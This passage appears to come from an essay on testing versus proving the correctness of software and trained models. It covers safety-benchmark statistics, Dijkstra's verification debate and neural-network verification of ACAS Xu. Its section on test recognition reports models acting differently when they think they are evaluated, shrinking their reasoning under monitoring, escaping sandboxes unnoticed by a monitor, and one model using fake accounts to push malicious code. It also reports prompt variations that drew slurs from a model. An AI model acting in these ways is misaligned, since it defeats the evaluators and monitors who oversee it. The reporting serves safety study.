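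This method gets more information from each test than the rule of three, which uses only whether an answer was harmful. It does so partly by using the probabilities that the model computes for its output, so it doesn't treat the model entirely as a black box. The forecast still assumes that the regular pattern continues beyond the prompts tested and that later prompts come from the same population. An attacker who searches for the worst prompt violates the second assumption.

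### Deciding whether an answer is harmful

Every calculation so far assumes that the tester can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one. For the multiplier, the tester can check answers against a second, trusted way of multiplying. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, observes that conventional testing relies on repeatable behaviour and a clear test oracle (a way to tell whether an output is correct), and that machine learning systems violate both assumptions. For a safety benchmark, the oracle is a judgement, which developers usually leave to another model because there are too many answers for people to read.

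Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, checked how reliable such judgements are. They began with something close to a specification, the safety claims that Anthropic and OpenAI had published about Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They found 56 claims in the parts they examined. Only 29 were testable by sending prompts to the model, and a standard benchmark contained suitable prompts for only 17 of those.

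They then took 97 harmful requests from that benchmark and had a program produce 1,836 variations by replacing words, paraphrasing, or changing the group of people a request was about. Both models refused more than 95 percent of the original requests. Three automated classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but complied with a variation. Three researchers read all 312 and confirmed 19.

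Most of the other cases the classifiers flagged were false positives. In 159 cases, the variation had lost the harmful intent of the original, so a helpful answer was not a failure. In another 94, the model had not really complied. A report based on the classifiers alone would have overstated the number of failures by a factor of 16. The 19 confirmed failures still contradicted six of the nine claims the team could test this way.

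The researchers often disagreed too. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.56 when judging the flagged cases and 0.46 on the prior question of whether compliance with a harmful request would count against a given claim. For example, a harmful answer would confirm the published claim that models "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts".

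In another example, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.8 abstained too readily on a test of social bias, but that this did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. The model refused to list slurs against one ethnic group. When the program changed the group, the model listed slurs, and it did so again in four repetitions. Moshood and colleagues count this as a counterexample to Anthropic's claim. Anthropic could reply that it was describing results on the bias test and made no promise about slurs. The answer was clearly bad, but whether it violates the specification depends on what the specification means, a question that does not arise for multiplication.

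The judge's errors also affect a clean result. If the judge notices only a share s of harmful answers, then after n answers with no recorded failure, the upper bound is about 3/(s × n) instead of 3/n. A judge that missed half of the harmful answers would double the bound for AdvBench to about 1.15 percent. We cannot estimate s for the study's classifiers from its results, because the researchers read only the answers the classifiers flagged.

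### When a model can recognise a test

The multiplier could not treat a test differently from ordinary use. A language model may be able to, because prompts written for a test often differ from what real users send. Training only has to produce a program whose output depends on features that distinguish tests from use, which requires nothing mental. Volkswagen's engineers wrote such a program by hand for diesel cars. It detected laboratory emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them.

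The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. Its December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, describes several properties that made models easy to oversee and are now weakening. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives details. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning trace that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found in its tests that agents wrote much shorter reasoning traces when told that a monitor was watching.

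The 96 percent covers only whether the model considered that a situation might be a test, not whether it acted on the answer. Anthropic tried to measure the latter in its own audit of Mythos 5.2, as cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity went through each transcript. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimated how this changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour became better or worse.

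*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

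peralice calls the result very tentative. It comes from a couple of days' work with a single added sentence, picked as the most telling of the prompt changes in an earlier experiment. The added sentence may also have worked partly as a hint about what the user wanted. And the 34 percent is itself a test result, so it does not tell us how often the model takes shortcuts in real work.

If a model's behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test, its probability of failure may differ between the test and use, and passing the benchmark bounds only the probability in tests. Suppose a model fails on 1 percent of harmful requests in use, recognises nine out of ten test prompts, and never fails on one it recognises. It then fails on 0.1 percent of test prompts, and its chance of passing all 520 is 59 percent, compared with 0.5 percent if it recognised none. If it recognised every test prompt,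 it would pass a benchmark of any length and still fail on 1 percent of harmful requests in use.

A model's answers can also lose their independence if it recognizes that it is being tested. Kaur points out that if a model infers this at some point and follows one policy from then on, all its later answers reflect that inference. Hundreds of safe answers may then provide little more information than one.

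A tester of the multiplier could trust that no engineer would build one that failed only outside the tests. There is less reason for such trust with a trained model, and the experiments above reduce it further. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing the tests. Both explanations predict good test results, so more such results cannot show which is right.

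One response is to collect evidence from actual use, where the requests are by definition representative. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends keeping pre-release tests but relying mainly on gradual release, live monitoring and incident handling. Some failures will happen under this approach, and it works only if somebody notices them.

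AISI's researchers tested how well a monitor could detect models breaking out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning traces. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than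 they had expected.

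## The domino puzzle: why Dijkstra wanted proof, and what his critics answered

Clean test results can put an upper limit on a program's likely failure rate, but Dijkstra wanted to know that the program would never fail. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (EWD1036), a talk for a computer science conference, Dijkstra (1988) used a domino puzzle to explain how a short argument can cover every case.

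### Thirty-one dominoes

Removing two opposite corner squares from a chessboard leaves 62 squares. Each domino covers two adjacent squares, so 31 dominoes have the same total area as the remaining board. The puzzle is whether they can cover it.

One could try every arrangement. The board has 108 places where a domino can lie, and there are about 10^27 ways to choose 31 of them. A search program can skip nearly all of these by abandoning an arrangement as soon as two dominoes overlap, so a modern computer can finish the search and find that no arrangement works. But the search doesn't show why, and a 10 by 10 board would need a new search.

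Dijkstra coloured the squares black and white, as on a chessboard. Every domino covers one white square and one black one, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, which the dominoes cannot cover.

This argument doesn't depend on any particular arrangement of dominoes. It works for every rectangle whose sides are both even, and since there are infinitely many of those, no search could replace it. It can fail when a side is odd. On a 3 by 4 rectangle, the opposite corners have different colours, so removing them leaves equal numbers of black and white squares, and five dominoes can cover the rest.

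Dijkstra's moral was that we should deal with all the members of a large set "by ignoring them and working with the set's definition". A program's text defines the set of all its possible executions. He therefore wanted programmers to reason about the text and forget, for the time being, that a computer can run it.

Peter Denning, the editor of Communications of the ACM, published the talk with replies from seven colleagues in December 1989 as a debate, *Teaching Computing Science* (Denning, 1989). Two of the colleagues objected to the puzzle. Richard Hamming, a Turing Award winner, called the step from one puzzle to all programs fallacious. Jacques Cohen, who worked on programming languages, pointed out that exhaustive search is sometimes the only hope. His example was the four-colour theorem, the theorem that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any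 map. Mathematicians proved it by reducing the infinitely many maps to a finite list of cases, which a computer then checked.

Hamming and Cohen were right that a program isn't guaranteed to have a short argument that it is correct, but Dijkstra had never said that every program has one. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* he gave up on proving arbitrary programs correct and looked for "intellectually manageable" programs, which he thought were the only ones programmers should write. Developers who train a model give up most of this choice, because training selects weights for how well they fit the examples, not for how easily anyone can reason about them.

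### The same move on a program

Dijkstra had already shown what reasoning about the text looks like in *Notes on Structured Programming* (EWD249), the manuscript with the 27-bit multiplier. Dijkstra took two instructions that work on two numbers, r and dd:

1. Halve dd.
2. If dd is now less than or equal to r, subtract dd from r.

He claimed that if 0 ≤ r < dd is true before these instructions, it is true again after them. After the program halves dd, 0 ≤ r < 2 × dd. If dd ≤ r, the program subtracts dd from r, which leaves 0 ≤ r < dd. If dd > r, it subtracts nothing, and 0 ≤ r < dd is already true. Programmers call such a relation an invariant. Like the colouring argument, this proof uses no particular values.

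The two instructions come from a program that finds the remainder when a is divided by d. The program starts with r equal to a and dd equal to d, and doubles dd until it exceeds r. Then it repeats the two instructions until dd is back at d. To divide 100 by 7, it doubles 7 up to 112 and continues as follows:

| | dd | r |
|---|---|---|
| After the doubling | 112 | 100 |
| After one repetition | 56 | 44 |
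| After two | 28 | 16 |
| After three | 14 | 2 |
| After four | 7 | 2 |

In every row, r is at least 0 and less than dd. A program that simply set r to 0 would also meet this condition, so Dijkstra needed a second invariant, that r always differs from a by a multiple of d. This is true at the start, when r equals a, and it stays true because the program changes r only by subtracting dd, which is d times a power of two. The program halves dd exactly as often as it doubled it, so it must stop. When it does, r is less than d and differs from a by a multiple of d, which is what "remainder" means. The proof covers every a from 0 upwards and every positive d.

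Programmers can now leave such checks to a tool. Toccata's *Euclidean division* gives a modern version of a simpler division program that Tony Hoare published in 1969. The programmer writes the specification and the invariant into the program text, and names a quantity that shrinks with each repetition so the tool can also prove the loop ends.

In the same notes, from 1970, Dijkstra admitted after a proof for another simple loop that its "pomp and length" infuriated him too, and that he would not dare, "at least at present", to make such proofs every programmer's duty. But by 1988 he was proposing an introductory course in which students would prove their programs correct, in a programming language that the university had deliberately not installed, so that nobody would be tempted to test.

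### Half a conjecture

Given a = −3 and d = 7, the remainder program returns −3, but mathematicians would usually say that the remainder is 4. The program is still correct if its specification covers only values of a from 0 upwards, but it is wrong if the specification includes negative numbers.

This is why Dijkstra called a program by itself "half a conjecture". A conjecture is a statement that may turn out to be true or false, and a list of instructions can't be either. The specification supplies the other half, making a complete conjecture such as "For every a ≥ 0 and d > 0, this program leaves the remainder in r".

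He wanted people to talk accordingly. They describe a program with one bug as almost correct, but a program with one error is simply wrong, so he asked them to say "error". (In the same talk he repeated his objection to human words for programs.)

Most trained models are half a conjecture in this sense, because they have no specification. Studying a model's weights may reveal what it does, but cannot establish what it is supposed to do.

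### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that Dijkstra's side had misunderstood mathematics. Mathematicians hardly ever write out formal derivations. They come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it in their own words, generalise it and use the result elsewhere. A proof alone is weak evidence, because readers can miss its errors. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later. More recently, an American and a Japanese group had reached contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake.

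De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs never go through this process because they are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and comes back to 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". No one will read the proof, so the programmer has to accept it on faith. Such faith can also be dangerous. De Millo and colleagues were reminded of the Titanic by the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, who had made no special provision for run-time errors because verified programs should not have any.

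They also doubted that the word would ever appear, because they believed that any program large enough to be useful contains errors. This prediction has failed. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) describes seL4, the core of an operating system, as verified in all its functions, and says the evidence suggests that people do not find bugs in verified code.

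The argument about readers is also much weaker now. A proof checker applies the same rules to line 20,000 as to line 1, and its code can be short enough for people to examine closely. They then need to trust the checker rather than the proof. This matters more now that language models can also write proofs.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who later won the Turing Award, answered De Millo and colleagues at the time in a *Letter to the Editor*. Commenting on the letter later, he credits them with excellent observations but thinks they drew the wrong conclusions. In his view, they offered a choice between sensible engineering without any verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted, though he concedes that there were quite a few such supporters.

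Ten years later, in Denning's debate, Richard Karp, another Turing Award winner, repeated part of the objection. He wrote that a formal proof of even a moderately complex algorithm contained more detail than people could tolerate, and that the prospects for automatic proof were bleak. Dijkstra replied that in his experience a well-chosen notation made proofs shorter than words could. He expected informal mathematics to disappear in about fifty years, and noted that he would not be around to see it if he was wrong.

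Two of the 1979 objections are harder to answer. One is that small changes can ruin a program in unpredictable ways, so a proof of one version may be worthless for the next. Dijkstra agreed about the small changes but concluded that programs need proof because they are so fragile. A tool can now repeat many of the checks after a change, but a person or another tool must still repair any parts of the proof that no longer hold.

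The other concerns the specification, which a person has to write and other people have to read. A specification for division takes two lines, but De Millo and colleagues reported that the one for the French national railway's payroll involved more than 3,000 pay rates. A proof checker can verify that a program applies all of these rates as written, but not that the rates are correct.

### A proved program on a real machine

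In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) raised an objection that no proof checker can remove. An algorithm is an abstract structure that we can prove theorems about, but a program in a computer's memory is part of a physical machine and causes things to happen there. No theorem can guarantee what a physical object will do, so Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". For example, a sound proof that a program divides correctly on a correct processor would not have stopped it from returning wrong answers on the faulty Pentium chip.

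Fetzer's article drew many angry letters. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), looked for what was worth keeping on each side. Fetzer was attacking a view that someone had actually held, since Hoare had once written that all consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. Bevier, Smith and Young, who defended verification, replied that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter, and that anyone who denies that the two are connected must also deny that physical science is possible.

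Barwise thought Fetzer was clearer than his opponents about the difference between a computer and a mathematical model of it. A correctness proof is about the model. It applies to the physical computer only if the computer fits the model, and no proof can establish that it does. The same is true of every calculation about a bridge. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, because we know quite well how a program makes a computer act and can describe it faithfully.

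Dijkstra had given much the same answer in 1970, in EWD249. He wrote that someone who proves a program correct for a perfect world should not be amazed when an imperfect machine spoils the result. His remedy was to list the machine properties the proof relies on. The remainder program relies on exact whole-number arithmetic from 0 to 2a. If a is more than half the largest number the computer can store, the doubling may go wrong, and the programmer can use the list to see where to look.

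He illustrated this with a blunder of his own. When he helped to implement ALGOL 60, his team tried to be helpful by treating two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last digit. Programmers could then no longer conclude from a = b and b = c that a = c, and the team quickly reversed the decision.

Somebody still has to check that the machine has the listed properties. David Parnas, a software engineer, argued in Denning's debate that only testing can reveal a component that does not behave as its mathematical model predicts, and that testing also catches mistakes in the proof. He wrote that no branch of engineering treats testing and mathematics as alternatives. Hamming was ruder, calling a proved program a paper program on a paper machine.

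Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against people who claim that verification lets us abandon testing. Dijkstra came close to this view, with his hope that the number of necessary tests would fall to zero and his course without a computer. The developers of seL4 still test the parts that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations that it does not cover, speed and timing, and whether the verified functions are the ones that users expected.

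In *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, Achim Brucker, who works on software security, imagines air passengers choosing between two new aircraft, one that has a formal proof of correctness but has never flown, and one that has no proof but has completed more than 1,000 test flights. He expects his readers to hesitate about the first, and recommends proving the most critical parts and testing the whole system.

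By the rule of three, the thousand crash-free flights only put the crash rate below about one in 330, and no one would board an airliner that crashed that often. Passengers trust the tested aircraft mainly because they assume that if it flies well in many conditions, it will also fly well in the conditions between them.

In the 1988 talk, Dijkstra used a hammer to illustrate the same assumption. If it works on the smallest nail and the largest, we trust it for every size in between. This is unsafe for a program, because changing a single bit can change everything. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. The choice between the two aircraft therefore depends on how much of each is software.

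### Software that became reliable anyway

Hoare helped found the field of program proof, and at the Rome conference in 1969 he called exhaustive testing futile. Yet a quarter of a century later, in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) asked why most software worked without any proof. He noted that telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code. Software errors explained only about ten of several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers, and most of those ten resulted from wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

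Hoare's explanation begins with well-run factories, where engineers treat a failed test as evidence about the production line as much as about the product, and look for the cause in the line. He thought good software companies did the same, so that their tests measured the programmers' methods and skill. He recommended designing far more tests than anyone could run and choosing among them at random at the last minute, so that programmers under pressure could not adapt the program to the tests. Developers of language models face a similar danger of adapting their models to published benchmarks.

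Many programmers correct each error as it turns up, which Hoare compared to killing only the mosquitoes that bite. This works, though one would expect it to fail. He conjectured that there are two kinds of error, one that shows up at once and another that hardly ever does. Most people use a program in much the same few ways, so once the errors that affect those uses are fixed, users rarely meet the rest.

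Hoare estimated how many errors remain in a mature system. A typical newly found error might not occur again for 5,000 years, so if users report 100 such errors a year, the system must contain about half a million. Correcting every reported error for a thousand years would remove only a fifth of them.

Programmers also protect systems against errors they have not found. They add redundant checks, reject implausible messages, and reset suspicious records to safe values. Hoare reported that programs that check a system's own records had lengthened the time between crashes from hours to months. He gave theory more credit than his title suggests, saying that research on proof had taught programmers to avoid tangled jumps, declare what kind of value each variable may hold, and hide the inner workings of one part from the others.

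This is consistent with Dijkstra's statement about testing, since tests had not ruled out Hoare's half a million errors. But it contradicts his expectation that programs would stay unreliable until programmers proved them correct. For many purposes, people need only a program that seldom fails on the tasks they use it for, and ordinary engineering produced such programs.

This approach worked less well against attackers, who look for bugs that ordinary users rarely encounter. The computer scientist John Regehr revisited Hoare's question in a blog post with the same title, *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* He describes an industry that releases software, repairs it after each attack and supports a market in undiscovered flaws. He knows of no better way out than formally proving security properties.

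Hoare's account only partly fits trained models. Developers can surround a model with checks, as telephone engineers did with their exchanges. But when they retrain a model on the prompts that made it misbehave, they are mostly fixing individual failures, because they seldom know what in the training process caused them. Users of a language model can also type anything they like, so it is less certain that they will keep to a few familiar uses.

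### Knowing what to ask for

The most serious objections in Denning's debate were about specifications. M. H. van Emden, who liked Dijkstra's course, thought that proving every program correct would remove only the minor part of the trouble with software. The major part, he thought, is that people do not know what they want until they see a program that does something else. He wanted students to run their programs to find errors in the specification. Karp quoted his colleague John Ousterhout, who thought large programs were "inherently unspecifiable". Many of the subtlest bugs in Ousterhout's operating system, Sprite, arose because its designers had been wrong about how it should behave.

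Terry Winograd, known for early work in AI, asked what the drawing program on his computer should do if he started to draw a rectangle and dragged the cursor out of the window. He did not see how anyone could answer without thinking about the program's behaviour, which Dijkstra wanted to banish from the discussion.

In his short and unusually polite closing reply, Dijkstra pointed out that he had proposed only an introductory course, and then separated two questions. The "pleasantness problem" is whether a system that meets the specification is the system we would like to have. The "correctness problem" is how to design a system that meets it. He called the specification a "logical firewall" between the two problems because the first needs psychology and experiment, while the second needs symbol manipulation.

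This answers Winograd and van Emden fairly well. Designers have to decide whether the rectangle should stop at the edge of the window, continue out of sight or vanish, and trying each version on users is a good way to decide. Once they have chosen, a proof can show that the program does what they chose. Ousterhout's objection remains, because Dijkstra promised benefits only "whenever we succeed in erecting such a firewall", and Ousterhout doubted that people could do so for large systems.

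Dijkstra had a partial answer to that too. In 1970, in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, he called it a superstition that proofs are impractical when the requirements are not completely known. He said people who believed this were confusing "exact" with "complete". Even when the requirements are incomplete, some broad characteristics may be known exactly, and a programmer can prove that the program has them. For example, everyone can agree that a drawing program should reopen a saved drawing unchanged, even though no one can say completely what makes a drawing program good.

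William Scherlis, an advocate of formal methods, recommended something similar in the 1989 debate. He wanted to prove small theorems about large systems and rely on less formal methods for everything else. Dijkstra saw an incomplete specification as a stage in the design, with details the programmer would fill in later, whereas Scherlis expected large systems to keep their informal parts.

Scherlis's version suits trained models better, because for many of their tasks nobody expects to ever fill in the details. Their developers also don't have much of a firewall between choosing the right requirement and meeting it. If they train a model on people's ratings, the ratings record only what those people liked about particular answers. When the model then answers a new question badly, developers often have no way to tell whether it failed to meet the requirement or met the wrong one.

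Developers can still state some requirements exactly. A bank that lets a language model handle its customers' payments has no complete specification of good service. But "never transfer more than the account balance" is exact, and a short conventional program between the model and the accounts can provably enforce it. "Never mislead the customer" matters at least as much, but nobody knows how to state it precisely enough to prove that a system obeys it.

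## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: a trained system with a written specification

A conventional program can enforce a bank's payment limit from outside the model. For some tasks, people can also state exact requirements for a trained network itself and use a tool to prove that the network meets them. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

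### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a table of scores for possible advice. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a problem of decision under uncertainty, and computed which advice would best reduce collisions without raising too many needless alerts. The table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce its scores. Together the networks take up less than three megabytes.

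Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe how these networks work. The advice depends on seven quantities. The designers allowed only nine values for the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and five for the previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network receives the other five quantities as inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
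- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

Each network returns a score for each of five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

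Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none of those encounters produced a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below two in a million for similar encounters. Testing every input is infeasible, because the network's five 32-bit inputs have about 10^48 combinations.

### Two requirements as formulas

Because people had defined the task before anyone trained a network, they could write down exactly what some of the advice should be. Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network must not say "clear of conflict":

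If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then score(clear) > min(all five scores).

The angles are in radians, and half a turn is about 3.14, so a ψ of at least 3.10 means the aircraft are flying in almost exactly opposite directions.

Property 5 demands one particular piece of advice. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise a strong right turn:

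If 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400, then score(strong right) = min(all five scores).

Each formula covers infinitely many situations. They are partial specifications, exact without being complete in Dijkstra's sense.

### Splitting a network into cases

The hidden units in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can decide whether a set of linear constraints has a solution.

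Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two hidden units. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the output is the sum of the two units' outputs. Suppose the requirement is that the output never exceeds 2 when x is between −1 and 2. A verifier looks for a violation in each of the four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible x | Output | Largest output |
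|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 2 | x | 2 |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the cases allows an output above 2, so the requirement holds for every real number in the range. If the required maximum were 1.5, the second case would contain a violation, such as x = 1.8. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on that input.

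Each additional unit doubles the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network has 2^300 cases, about 2 × 10^90. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, Dijkstra wanted the cases in an argument to "combine additively, rather than multiplicatively". Training does not produce the simple descriptions of each part that would make this possible.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Their proof builds networks that encode logic puzzles. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

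1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU can compute the maximum, so a network can check whether an assignment of values satisfies a long list of "this or that or the other" conditions. To find out whether the network's output can reach a certain value, a verifier has to solve the puzzle.

### How bounds remove cases

A verifier for real networks has to avoid checking most of the cases. The simplest way is to calculate bounds. In the small network, x lies between −1 and 2, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second unit's between 0 and 1. Their sum is therefore at most 3. If the requirement were a maximum of 3, this bound would prove it without checking any cases.

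These bounds are too loose to prove a maximum of 2, because they don't reflect that the two units are never both large. The verifier can split on the first unit only, so it needs two cases instead of four. If the first unit is on, x is at least 0, so the second unit's output is 0 and the network's output is at most 2. If the first unit is off, the network's output is at most 1.

Better bounds can make even this split unnecessary. The verifier can bound each unit's output with a straight line that lies on or above it over the whole range, instead of a fixed maximum. The line is 2(x + 1)/3 for the first unit and (2 − x)/3 for the second. Their sum is (x + 4)/3, which is at most 2 when x is at most 2, so this proves the requirement in one step. The lines keep information that the fixed bounds discarded, because one line rises with x while the other falls.

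Reluplex, the verifier built by Katz and colleagues, also postpones splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints, by letting units temporarily break the ReLU rule. Suppose it looks for an x between 0 and 1 that gives the small network an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every value at 0 and raises the network's output to 0.5, which requires the first unit to output 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises the input, and then x, to 0.5. The second unit now receives −0.5 and returns 0, as the ReLU rule requires, so the search succeeds without a split. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled the state of all the others.

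### What Reluplex proved

Earlier specialised tools had managed networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex gave these results for the ACAS Xu networks, with running times rounded to hours:

| Property | Proved | Violated | Ran out of time | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
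| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
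| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Across the 171 pairs of a property and a network, Reluplex proved the property in 130, refuted it in 36 and left five undecided. The running times total about ten days.

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault, a situation in which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the team planned to retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights, so someone would have to prove all of that network's properties again.

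The 35 violations of property 2, however, were due to a fault in the requirement. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues report that people later judged this behaviour acceptable. This fits van Emden's view that people learn what they want by seeing a program do something else. Here a verifier produced the exact situations in which the network broke the rule.

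For property 3, Reluplex made about 52,000 splits across the 42 networks. The result covers every allowed input, but it is more like the computer search through domino arrangements than the colouring argument, because it doesn't explain why the network satisfies the property and no part of it can be reused for the next network. A shorter proof would require understanding how the network computes its scores.

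### The scale of verification in 2026

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition, VNN-COMP, which still includes the ACAS Xu networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. There are 15 more questions than in 2017 because the competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks. Most leading tools now combine linear bounds with splitting and run many cases at once on graphics processors.

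The other networks in the competition range from about 100 weights to 138 million. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) shows that the largest, an image classifier, was already the largest a year earlier. The winning tool in 2026 settled all 18 questions about it. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of some traffic-sign classifiers with at most 1.8 million weights, although the winner refuted 36. Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends a lot on how many units a tool can fix as on or off from the bounds alone. A question about tiny changes to one image leaves fewer units undecided than a question about a wide range of inputs.

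Many of the questions concern robustness, meaning whether the answer stays the same when an input changes slightly. Others, closer to the ACAS Xu properties, concern whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within the limits of the lines, or whether an estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life moves in the right direction when a measurement changes. In 2026 the organisers introduced a new format for writing properties, which also allows requirements that relate several networks to each other.

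These tools are only beginning to handle language. Some of the competition's networks are transformers, which have the same basic architecture as language models. One set of questions concerns two transformers that classify images, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights each. The winner proved 123 of 200 properties for them. Another set, the closest to a language task, concerns two classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. One detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The best tools settled all 1,080 questions, and the answer was no for 662. A yes covers only the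 box, and other paraphrases may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger model that produces the numbers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies similar bounds to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. The method checks whether the model still predicts the same next token after a tiny change to the numbers that represent its input. For changes of up to 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples. The bounds were sometimes wrong with a smaller safety multiplier, so the researchers doubled them and then found no more errors in their checks. This is good evidence that the bounds hold, but it rests on testing, so it is not a proof in Dijkstra's sense.

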